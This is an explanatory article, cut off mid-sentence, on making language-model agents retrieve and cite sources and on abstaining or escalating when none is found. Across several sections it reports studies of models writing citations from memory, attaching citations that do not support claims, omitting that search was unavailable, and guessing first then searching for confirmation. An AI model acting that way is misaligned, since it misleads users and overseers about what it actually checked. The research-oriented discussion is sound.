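# Requiring language model agents to retrieve and cite sources, and what they should do when no source is found

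## What the safeguard is and what it protects against

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A language model agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It can run a search, open a file or send a message, then use the result to choose its next step. Companies use agents to answer customers and write research reports, and in both jobs an agent can write fluent, specific sentences that nothing supports. To guard against this, designers can require the agent to look up sources, base its claims on what it finds and cite those sources. They must also decide what the agent does when the search finds nothing useful.

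The weakness comes from how models generate text. A model with no record of a date will still predict something that looks like one, because a date usually follows such a question, and training often rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance. People call the result a hallucination, but that word covers several different faults. The term *unsupported claim* is narrower and means a statement that no source available to the agent supports, whether or not it is true. An *answer from memory* is one the model draws from its training instead of from retrieved text.

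Suppose a customer asks a railway company's customer-service agent how long she has to claim a refund on a group day ticket. The agent can search the company's policy documents, which give a 28-day deadline for single tickets and another rule for season tickets but don't mention group day tickets. The agent can still write "You have 28 days from the date of travel", and the customer has no way to tell whether this is correct. If it is wrong, she may miss the real deadline, or the company may have to honour a promise that nobody there meant to make.

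### How retrieval works

*Retrieval* means searching a document store or the web and placing the results in the model's input. For the refund question it takes four steps:

1. The agent turns the customer's message into a query, such as "refund deadline group day ticket".
2. A search system compares the query with the stored documents and returns the closest passages.
3. Software copies those passages into the model's input, next to the question.
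4. The model writes its answer from the question and the passages together.

The technique got its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation, from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned every passage *z* into a list of numbers **d**(*z*), a second turned the question *x* into a list **q**(*x*), and the system ranked passages by

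$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

so that a passage scored higher the better its numbers matched those of the question. During training the system kept the top five or ten. A ranking of this kind has a top five for every question, including a question that no document answers. The railway's search will return the passage on single tickets, simply because it is the nearest thing in the store.

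Lewis and colleagues' system searched once and then answered, but current agents usually do more. In *Reasoning–Search–Augmented LLMs*, Poudel, Chapagain and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle of planning, querying, retrieving, integrating, verifying and stopping, in which what the agent has found so far shapes the next query and the decision to stop. They also note that a model with retrieved text in its input can still produce statements that the text contradicts or does not support. Retrieval alone therefore does not ensure *grounding*, which means basing an output on identified sources. The *citation requirement* adds that each factual claim must point to a retrieved source that supports it.

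In the refund case, the agent cannot honestly cite any source. This is *missing evidence*, which means that the available sources do not settle the question. The agent can then *abstain*, by declining to answer and saying so, or *escalate*, by passing the question on to a further search, the user, another agent or a person in charge. A sensible agent would tell the customer that the policy documents contain no deadline for her ticket and send the question to a member of staff. But if a document did give the deadline, under the heading "party fares", and the agent reported that it had found nothing, that would be a *false refusal*.

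### Where the approach came from

The approach took shape between 2020 and 2023, on models that are now far out of date. Lewis and colleagues contributed the retrieval step, though their system did not cite sources. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to operate a text-only web browser. When the model issued a "quote" command, the software stored the page title, domain and extract as a reference, and the model could write its answer only once it had at least one reference. This was partly because human raters find it much easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Three months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, presented DeepMind's GopherCite, which attached a quotation to each claim and could be constrained to quote the source word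 for word. It could also decline to answer. On a filtered set of factual questions, raters judged 80% of its answers both plausible and supported, and 90% when it skipped the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, the first automatic benchmark for text with citations, which scores fluency, correctness and citation quality. Citation quality is measured by how many claims are supported by their citations and how many citations support their claims. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counted nine later studies that reused ALCE. Only one other benchmark had been reused, in two studies.

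### True, supported, and really there

A claim can be true, a source can support it, and its citation can point to something that exists, but each of these can hold without the others. People tend to treat them as the same thing, which makes it easy to overrate a requirement to cite.

A claim can be true even when the agent has no source for it. Suppose the agent writes "28 days" from memory, with no citation, and the railway does apply 28 days to group tickets. The claim is true, but nothing the agent could consult supports it. Lewis and colleagues measured something similar. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, their system still got it right 11.8% of the time on one set of questions. Anyone who tests an agent only for correct answers will count these as successes and learn little about what the agent does when it doesn't know the answer.

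An answer can also be supported by a source and still be wrong. Suppose the railway cut the deadline for single tickets to 14 days last month but forgot to update the document. An agent that answers "28 days" is wrong, even though the document fully supports its answer. The document supports the answer whether or not the agent cites it. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the attached quotation, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Some of the failures took quoted satire, metaphor or fiction literally. The gap between support and truth is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because the TruthfulQA questions were chosen to elicit false answers.

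A citation can also be real but fail to support the claim. Suppose the agent tells the customer she has 28 days to request a refund for her group ticket and links to the company's refund page. The link works and the page is genuine, but it contains nothing about group tickets. This may well be worse than no citation. Nakano and colleagues warned that WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative partly because of their citations, and that people might therefore rely on them too much.

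### How often citations turn out to be invented

Existence is the easiest of these properties to check, so the best large-scale figures concern it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and the journal archive PubMed Central. They looked up each title in large bibliographic databases, cleaned up the titles they couldn't find, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some references would fail this lookup even without language models, because they contain typing errors or cite obscure sources, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models spread as a baseline and counted only the excess.

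That excess rose sharply from mid-2024. By August 2025 it stood at 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in the social sciences and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025, assuming the trend up to August held for the rest of the year. Most appear one or two at a time among genuine references, and few papers have mostly invented references. Review caught few of them, and 85.3% of the invented references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints were still there in the published journal version.

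The exact number may be unreliable. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of survey papers about AI, withdrew its earlier figure of 17% after finding that errors in reading references from PDF files look just like invented references. Subtracting a baseline removes such errors only if they stay constant over time. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the audit with a study in *The Lancet* that found far fewer cases, with 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The *Lancet* study verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, which invented references may often lack, and this could explain part of the difference. Both studies found that the problem was growing. However, they measure what human authors let through into print rather than the error rate of any particular model, and the audit's data end more than a year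 ago.

More important for agent design, Zhao and colleagues checked only titles, so a real paper passes their test even if it does not support the sentence citing it. They consider this problem both more common and harder to detect.

### The KPMG report

One report shows both faults. In October 2025 KPMG International, which coordinates the member firms of the accounting and consulting group, published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, with short case studies of organisations using AI. The primary account of its errors is GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*. GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-written text and checking citations, so it has an interest in finding such cases, but it published its verdict on each of the report's 45 citations. It judged that five pointed accurately to a real source, 28 led to a real source but had a paraphrased title or some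 other made-up component, and 12 were too vague to trace.

GPTZero then compared the 33 traceable sources with the claims they accompanied. It labelled 12 as supporting the claim, 7 as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it. The accuracy of a citation was a poor guide to whether its source supported the claim. Of the five accurate citations, only one fully supported its case study. The citation for Škoda's in-car voice assistant had the wrong title and date, but its source supported the text. The citation for the Swiss bank UBS led to a real article under the right title, but that article describes no AI agents of the kind KPMG's report attributed to the bank. UBS called the claims "factually incorrect", according to the trade journal International Accounting Bulletin. Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and NHS Greater Manchester also disputed the report's statements about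 them.

KPMG had taken the report down by 13 June 2026, as Constantin reported in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (2026), and began a review of how it was produced. GPTZero suspects that an AI research tool supplied the citations and much of the case studies. It infers this from the pattern of errors, such as repeatedly paraphrased titles and topics listed in place of authors. The organisations' own objections do not depend on this inference.

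By then, trade publications were repeating the claims and chatbots were citing the report, according to GPTZero. An agent that retrieved KPMG's report and correctly cited its passage on UBS would have fully met the citation requirement while repeating a false claim from a real source.

If GPTZero is right about the cause, the incident also shows how a citation written from memory differs from a retrieved one. A language model can produce a reference by predicting a likely author, title and year, just as it can produce "28 days". In WebGPT, the reference came from the browser's record of the page. Readers can't see this difference in the finished text, and giving an agent a search tool doesn't ensure that its citations are retrieved, since it can run a search and still write its references from memory. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI search and research assistants may explain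 the steep rise after mid-2024, though they did not test this.

### One agent or several

In the cases so far, one agent both searches and answers. Many systems divide this work among several agents or components. With each *handoff*, the passing of a result from one to the next, the final answer is based less directly on the documents.

In a *supervisor architecture*, one agent assigns tasks to others and writes the final answer from their results. A supervisor at the railway might send one agent to search the policy documents and another to look up the booking, then reply to the customer without opening any documents itself.

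In a *swarm architecture*, peer agents read each other's output or pass tasks to one another, with no agent in overall charge. One agent might write "28 days" in a shared log as its best guess, and the next might mistake that for a finding and use it to draft the reply to the customer.

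## Why retrieval and citations reduce unsupported claims, and where the effect stops

Retrieval and the citation requirement work differently, and an agent can have either one without the other. Retrieval changes the text that a model writes from. The citation requirement limits which statements the agent may make and adds citations that others can check. Designers usually install the two together, so people tend to credit any improvement to the pair.

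### What retrieval changes

Because a model predicts each word from all the text in its input, adding passages changes how probable each possible answer is. Write *x* for the customer's question, *z* for the retrieved passages and *y* for the answer. Without a search, the answer comes from the first of these distributions, and with a search it comes from the second:

$$p(y \mid x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y \mid x, z)$$

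Suppose the customer had asked about a single ticket, which the railway's documents do cover. Without a retrieved passage, the words after "You have" depend on the refund rules of every company in the training data, so several numbers of days are plausible. Once the policy passage is in the input, "28" becomes far more likely, because a model tends to continue a text in line with what came before. What the model learned in training still influences the answer, so retrieval works only if the passage contains the answer and outweighs that influence.

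The first condition fails for the group day ticket because no passage gives the deadline. The passage on single tickets may even make the wrong answer, "28", more likely than it was before the search. The section "Detecting that the search found no adequate source" covers wrong answers of this kind.

Showing the model more of each source can also reduce unsupported claims. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model write cited briefs on 63 research questions, using excerpts of different lengths. The sources supported 45% of the cited claims when the model saw 400 characters per source and 58% when it saw 1,500, with most of the gain coming from the first doubling. When Chaganti skipped the search and gave the model the papers that experts had cited on each question, longer excerpts raised the figure from 37% to 58%. But longer excerpts don't make up for documents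 that the search misses. When the model had to rely on the search, its briefs cited only about 40% of the expert-cited papers, regardless of excerpt length.

### What the citation requirement changes

In the group day ticket example, suppose the agent has drafted "You have 28 days from the date of travel". The citation requirement means it needs a passage to support this sentence, and there isn't one. It can drop the sentence and tell the customer that the documents give no deadline. It can leave the sentence without a citation, which a simple program can detect and hold the answer back. Or it can cite the passage on single tickets, which is the worst outcome, though anyone who opens the passage can see that it covers a different ticket. Without the requirement, nothing in the reply would distinguish the unsupported sentence from the others.

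The requirement also makes claims easier to check. To check an uncited claim, someone has to work out where the answer might be and search the whole store, and a search that finds nothing is inconclusive. With a citation, they only have to compare the claim with one passage. The time saved depends on how specific the citation is. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check about 120 cited claims about research papers, because they had to understand the papers first. Checking a claim against a two-line policy clause would take seconds.

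All this assumes that the agent cites sources when told to. Chaganti's system was meant to cite sources in every sentence of its briefs, but between 51% and 64% of the sentences had no citation. The model had only 4 billion parameters, and larger ones probably follow such instructions better.

### Error rates with and without search

Fan and colleagues' benchmark is a fairly clean test of retrieval because they told the models to cite sources in every condition and varied only whether web search was on. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions from a simulated user. In the first three fields, an automated judge picked out individual claims, fetched the full text of the cited sources, and checked whether each reference existed as described and supported the claim. A claim failed if it failed either check.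 For programming, the judge instead looked for invented packages and functions in the response as a whole.

| Model | Web search | Average failure rate, all four fields | Faulty reference (research questions) | Content not supported (research questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | off | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
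| GPT-5.2-thinking | on | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the faulty references in both models. It reduced unsupported content less, especially for GPT-5.2-thinking, where about half the claims on research questions still went beyond their sources. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models differed because Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the search results. A model that finds the right paper but cannot open it is still writing about its contents from an abstract or from memory.

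Search didn't help in two cases, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.2-thinking failed slightly more often on legal questions with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%), and Opus 4.5 failed more often on programming questions with search (29.0%) than without it (25.7%).

A model can also repeat its own errors as a conversation continues, because its earlier replies become part of its input. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first reply reappeared later in the same conversation.

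Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, ran a similar comparison by sending four models 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT users' conversations. When a model chose to search, they reran the prompt with search switched off, and another model scored both answers for factuality on a five-point scale. Search raised the average score from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok 4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek-v4-flash, but lowered it from 3.41 to 3.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude searched on 825 prompts and GPT on only 140, so Claude may have searched on many questions it could already answer.

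These scores are rough. When three people rated 30 of the answers, the judge came within one point of their median only 67% of the time on factuality, and the raters agreed with one another about as much as they would by chance. Differences of half a point or more, in the same direction for three models, are probably real. Claude's small drop could easily be noise in the judging.

Newer models make fewer errors overall, though it is harder to say how much search contributes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. That comparison can't separate better retrieval from better memory or greater caution. OpenAI also gave the models tasks that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message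 failed to mention this. Without that disclosure, an answer from memory is presented as a researched one. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out about ten times as often as Astra.

### What the instruction to cite adds on its own

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of requiring citations. Fan and colleagues required them throughout, so there is no comparison without that requirement. When the models answered research questions without search, they had to write their references from memory, so the requirement added another source of error. In that condition, 28% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 39% of Opus 4.5's came with a faulty reference.

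*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compared three products on the same queries about the same documents. It found hallucinations in 2 of 15 responses from Google's NotebookLM, which attaches explicit citations, against 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. The paper attributes NotebookLM's lower rate to its combination of retrieval and citations. But this is weak evidence about citations, because the products also differ in their models, their instructions and how they feed documents to the model, and there were so few responses that a few different outcomes would close the gap.

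A proper test of the citation requirement would change only the instruction and keep the model, documents and questions the same. "How a supervisor agent turns a guess into a confident answer" covers an experiment with several agents that added a single sentence asking for citations. For a single agent, the case for requiring citations rests mainly on how they work. They show where support is missing and make claims easier to check, but this helps only if a program or a person acts on what they show. It is much less certain whether the instruction alone also makes a model more careful as it writes.

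### How well citations match claims in everyday use

Amani and colleagues also looked at what people actually receive. Users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated their chat histories, 171,264 conversations from 613 people, including logs of the searches and the pages they returned. The researchers analysed responses that involved a web search in several steps:

1. A language model split each response into single claims.
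2. Software collected the text of the pages that the response cited and of the other pages that the search had returned.
3. A second model call judged whether any of this text supported the claim. It considered the citations directly after the claim first, then the other citations in the response, then the pages that the search had returned but the response did not cite.
4. A model with web search scored claims for factuality from 1 to 5.

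They ran the same analysis on the replies to their 1,000 replayed prompts. They found that the attached citation supported 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the platform and setting. A citation elsewhere in the response supported a substantial further share. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims had support only in pages that the response never cited. The remaining claims, at least 15% to 20%, had no support in anything the search had returned and probably came from the model's memory.

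A reader who follows the link beside a claim will often not find the claim there, even when the agent retrieved a page that contains it. Invented links were not the main problem, since only about 1% to 2% of cited addresses appeared never to have existed.

Claims supported by the attached citation scored higher for factuality than claims with no support. In the ChatGPT conversations, the averages were 3.47 and 2.84. The gap was widest for Grok (4.40 against 3.40) and narrowest for DeepSeek (4.17 against 3.92). For Claude, the averages were 3.92 and 3.31, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

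Citing a source may not itself make a claim more accurate. In the study, ChatGPT's claims with support only in uncited pages averaged 3.33 for accuracy, nearly as high as its properly cited ones. Accuracy there was associated with having a supporting page among the search results, whether or not the response cited it. In the replayed prompts, however, GPT-5.3's claims scored 3.47 with an attached citation, 2.88 with support only in an uncited page and 2.60 with no support.

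The method is also partly circular. The model that scored factuality used web search, so it could more easily confirm claims that appear on a web page. Obscure claims that are true but appear on no page would score badly. The gap between supported and unsupported claims is probably real, since unsupported claims rest only on the model's memory, but its size is uncertain.

Checking a claim against a page can show that the two agree, but it can't show that the agent got the claim from the page.

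### Citations added to an answer from memory

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement, and *faithful* if the source was also among the retrieved documents and had a causal effect on the statement. When a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that seems to fit, they call the result *post-rationalisation*.

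In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany. It may have learned the answer "Berlin" so firmly in training that no document would change it. If it then cites a document that begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin", the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the model did not use the document to reach its answer. If it cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is also incorrect. In the first case, an agent that read and used the document would produce the same text. Comparing the answer with its source therefore can't show whether the document was used, so an experimenter has to change something and observe the effect.

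#### Planting a phrase

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere built to answer with citations, on questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. After the model answered a question with citations, they took a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended it to a document the model had not cited. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for the same statement. A few stray words are no reason to cite a document, so a model that cites it is matching words.

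In the cases where the original statement reappeared, the model cited the document containing the phrase 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control for how often the model would have cited each altered document without the planted phrase. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on him. They then planted the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from that answer in a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its input.

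This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web text. The control does not explain why these rates are far below 57%. For retrieved documents that the model had not cited for the claim, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the phrase restores the original input. The difference must come from the model, the choice of phrase or the scoring. Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, while Wallat and colleagues counted only those that reappeared. The control mattered more for documents that the answer already cited elsewhere. These documents still appeared among the citations 79% to 90% of the time with a planted phrase, but 100% of the time without one, so the first figure alone does not show that the phrase caused the citations.

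Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. These agents cited sources no more faithfully than the original model.

Planting tests how the model chooses its citation, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. In the Batman case, the model may well have taken Ledger's name from the article on him and then put the wrong citation number after the sentence.

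#### Changing the fact

Changing a fact in the retrieved passages can show whether a model's answer came from them or from memory. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. An answer with the false value had come from the passages, while one with the original value, which was no longer anywhere in the input, had come from memory. They dropped cases in which the answer contained neither value.

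In six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of testable claims came from the model's memory rather than the retrieved passages. Within one model family, the rate tended to rise with size. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation would not have helped a reader tell them apart.

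How often a model sticks to its memory depends heavily on the size of the change. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model stuck to its memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 years or more. But a model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage and judged it wrong rather than ignored it. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the value from the passages, added the one it remembered and objected that the source looked mistaken. The small changes are therefore the better guide to ordinary use.

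Details of the test's design also affect its results. In an early version, the researchers altered the body of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the true year. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Among claims whose value the 7-billion-parameter model could produce without any passages, 13.2% came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the others. This is mildly reassuring for the railway, because its own rules probably appeared rarely in the training data. The model is probably more likely to supply a common figure like "28 days" from memory, because so many companies use it.

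Abbas and colleagues tested an automatic checker, a standard model for judging whether one text supports another. It did no better than chance at distinguishing claims based on the passages from claims made from memory. They consider this unavoidable, because a language model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This explanation is convincing for ordinary documents, where the passage does agree. It explains less about their own experiment, in which the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory and the checker still missed the contradiction because it was poor at noticing a changed number.

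The evidence on unfaithful citations comes from open models that are small or old by current standards. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect these citations automatically, but their methods need access to a model's probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest models don't provide. Anyone who controls the documents can run the substitution test without those probabilities.

### When search only confirms a guess

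An agent that searches repeatedly can also rely on memory earlier, when it decides what to search for. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this with questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. It compares six models under two conditions. In the first, the models answered from memory, without tools. In the second, they could search a fixed collection of documents, but the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving irrelevant documents and misleading ones that looked relevant. A model got credit for a question if at least one of its four attempts was right.

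In the second condition, the average score fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with the useless search, even though an agent that found nothing useful could still have given the answer it would have given without tools. MiniMax M2.5, which had the best score without tools, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

This may be because, as *LiveBrowseComp* concludes from the search logs, the agents mostly guess first, then search for confirmation, and lose direction when they find none. With the collection intact, more than half of the models' queries started from names or ideas that first appeared in their own reasoning, and the share grew as the search went on. When the search returned a document with the answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

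To test agents on questions they couldn't answer by guessing, the researchers wrote 335 new ones that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both sets of questions.

Some of the drop from 26.1% to 6.2% could come from agents declining to repeat a guess they had failed to confirm, which is what the citation requirement is meant to achieve. The score alone doesn't show how much, because it counts only right answers, and an agent that replied "I found no source for this" would get the same zero as one that gave a wrong answer. But caution doesn't easily explain why agents made little use of documents that did contain the answer.

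In the railway example, the documents don't answer the question about the group day ticket, but several passages look as if they might. An agent with a search tool may not recognise this, and the misleading passages can make its answers less accurate than they would be without the tool. Tests should therefore include questions that the documents don't answer, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

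### Is a citation added afterwards still useful?

Suppose a customer asks about a single ticket. The agent answers "28 days" from memory, then finds and cites the policy page, which gives the same figure. The customer seems to have lost nothing, because she can open the page and read the rule, and the page is authoritative whether or not the agent relied on it. People often do the same thing. A librarian who remembers the answer and then fetches the book to show you has still been helpful.

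Abbas and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce, even if the two agree. That seems too strong for readers who open the source. It is closer to the truth for the many who don't, and who assume from the citation that the agent looked the answer up. Wallat and colleagues add that in law or medicine, readers may be unable to judge a complex document and so have to trust that the agent used it properly.

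An agent that searches only for support for an answer it remembers can also miss evidence against it. If the document store contains both the old page with the 28-day deadline and a newer notice that cuts it to 14 days, an agent that remembers "28" will find the old page and may never compare it with the notice. The customer then misses her deadline even though the citation is correct. An agent that bases its answer on the documents has at least some chance of noticing that they conflict.

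This matters more to a company than to any single customer because the company's documents change. If its agent answers from memory, a new policy may not change the answers, and nobody will notice the problem while the agent's memory matches the policy. The company can use Abbas and colleagues' method to test for this in advance by changing 28 to 30 in a test copy of the policy, asking the question again, and checking which number the agent gives.

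## Writing and enforcing the citation requirement

The instruction "Cite your sources" leaves most decisions to the agent. The agent could cite a whole handbook or one clause, put a single link under a long reply, or treat its own earlier message as a source. A designer has to settle these points first and then find a way to make the agent comply.

### Which sources count

The railway can limit its list of accepted sources to its current policy documents. The customer's message should not count, because she may have misremembered a rule. The agent's earlier replies should not count either, because the agent could then cite its own guess to support a later reply. *Deterministic, Model-Independent Grounding-Integrity Mechanisms for Retrieval-Augmented and Agentic Language-Model Systems* (Wenzel, 2026) proposes a register that separates primary evidence from derived evidence and treats anything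 recalled from the conversation as derived.

An agent that searches the open web also needs rules about source quality. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, testers noticed that early versions of the company's research agents tended to choose pages written to rank well in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, offers an optional rule that more than half of the citations should come from widely recognised outlets. That rule could backfire on narrow questions, where the best source may be a small organisation's own page.

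### How much text one citation covers

A single citation for a whole answer is the easiest to produce but the least useful, because the reader can't tell which sentence it supports. If each sentence needs a citation, a program can check for a marker after each full stop. Requiring a citation for each claim is more exact, since a sentence like "You have 28 days and can apply online" contains two claims that may need different sources. But splitting sentences into claims usually takes another model call, which can introduce errors. A reasonable compromise is to require a citation for each sentence and tell the agent to limit each sentence to one claim.

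Some sentences need an exemption from the citation requirement because they have no source to cite. These include greetings and statements about what the documents leave out, such as "The policy documents give no deadline for group day tickets". Without an exemption, the rule will block the agent from saying honestly that the documents don't answer the question.

The designer must also decide how much of a source the model should cite at a time. OpenAI's guide compares whole documents, blocks such as a paragraph or contract clause, and ranges of lines. Citing a whole document is imprecise, and line ranges are harder for the model to get right, so the guide recommends blocks for most systems. For the railway, a block would be one clause of the refund policy.

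### A pointer or a quotation

Quoting a source, rather than only pointing to it, lets readers check the claim without opening the source. Code can also verify a quotation by searching for its exact text in the source. But a genuine quotation may support only part of the claim.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often this happens in medicine. They used a language model to write 222 questions from specific sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, so they knew the guidelines contained the answers. Fourteen models received the same retrieved sections for each question and were told to answer in two or three sentences, attaching a short, exact quotation to every claim. Code checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, and another model judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim. Two people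 who labelled 70 cases agreed with that model about 90% of the time.

When details were missing from the quotations, the judge then searched for them in the sections the model had read. The last column adds the claims it could complete this way.

| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Fully supported by the attached quotations | Fully supported once text the model had read is included |
|---|---|---|---|
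| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to nearly every claim, but someone reading only the quotations could confirm little more than a third of the claims. When a claim couldn't be confirmed, it was usually because it contained a detail that the quotation left out. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended discussing low-dose aspirin, taken daily from 12 weeks, with a pregnant patient. The quotation covered the dose and the purpose but not the 12-week start.

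Most of the missing details were in the sections the model had read, so its main fault was in choosing quotations, although it may still have written some of those details from memory. The test was favourable because every question had an answer in the guidelines, so it can't show what the models would do with the group day ticket.

Quotations were less likely to fully support claims made in longer sentences. They fully supported 59% of Opus 5's quoted claims in sentences of fewer than 25 words, but only 28% in sentences of 35 or more. This is another reason to ask for one claim per sentence, although GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 5 at every length.

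A designer can also combine the two methods by having the model give only a pointer to a sentence or clause, while software copies the text from the store and displays it. The model then can't misquote, though it can still point to the wrong clause.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

An agent can add citations as it writes or attach them to a finished draft. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four sets of tasks, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It measured coverage, the share of expected citations that appeared in the answer, and how correct the citations were.

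On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but only 27% for coverage. Adding citations afterwards scored about 75% on both. The 94% is hard to interpret because the paper defines correctness partly by how many expected citations the system found, so missing citations should have lowered the score. Perhaps the score left out statements without a citation. On ALCE, the benchmark for cited answers, the more advanced method of adding citations afterwards scored 75% for coverage and 42% for correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for citing while writing. Human raters found every claim properly supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of answers cited during writing.

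A second pass can compare the whole draft with all the evidence, which probably explains the wider coverage. It also takes more computation, as *C$^2$-Cite* (2026) points out. The larger problem is that it builds in what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, a lead agent sends other agents to search, collects their findings and decides when it has enough. A separate citation agent then receives the documents and the report and finds the passages to cite, so the lead agent doesn't have to keep track of citations while it writes a long report. But an agent whose only job is to add citations may cite a loosely related passage, so its instructions should let it mark a sentence as unsupported. The citation agent should also search only the documents that the other agents read.

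A second pass adds little to a two-sentence reply about refunds, so the railway's agent can cite as it writes, and code can check the citations.

### Prompts, training and code

The cheapest way to get citations is to ask for them. OpenAI advises developers to specify the exact format of a citation, where it goes, when to use one, how to cite several sources, which formats to avoid and what to do when support is missing. It also recommends formats that its models saw in training, because unfamiliar ones cause more errors, especially when the model has little room to reason. A prompt for the railway might read:

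> After each sentence that states a company rule, give the identifier of one passage and quote the words from it that support every point in the sentence. Use only identifiers from the search results. Do not apply a rule for one ticket type to another. If no passage gives the rule, say so without a citation.

The wording of the citation instruction affects how well quotations support claims. Zhang and colleagues first asked models for a short quotation, then reran the test with that one instruction changed to ask for a quotation that supported every point of the claim. Among claims with a matching quotation, the share with full support rose for all fourteen models, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. For Opus 5, the share of all claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Part of that rise may be chance, because two repeat runs with the original prompt gave about 43%.

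Training can make citing a habit. An early example is AGREE, which Ye and Sun (2024), in *Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding*, describe. They built the training examples automatically:

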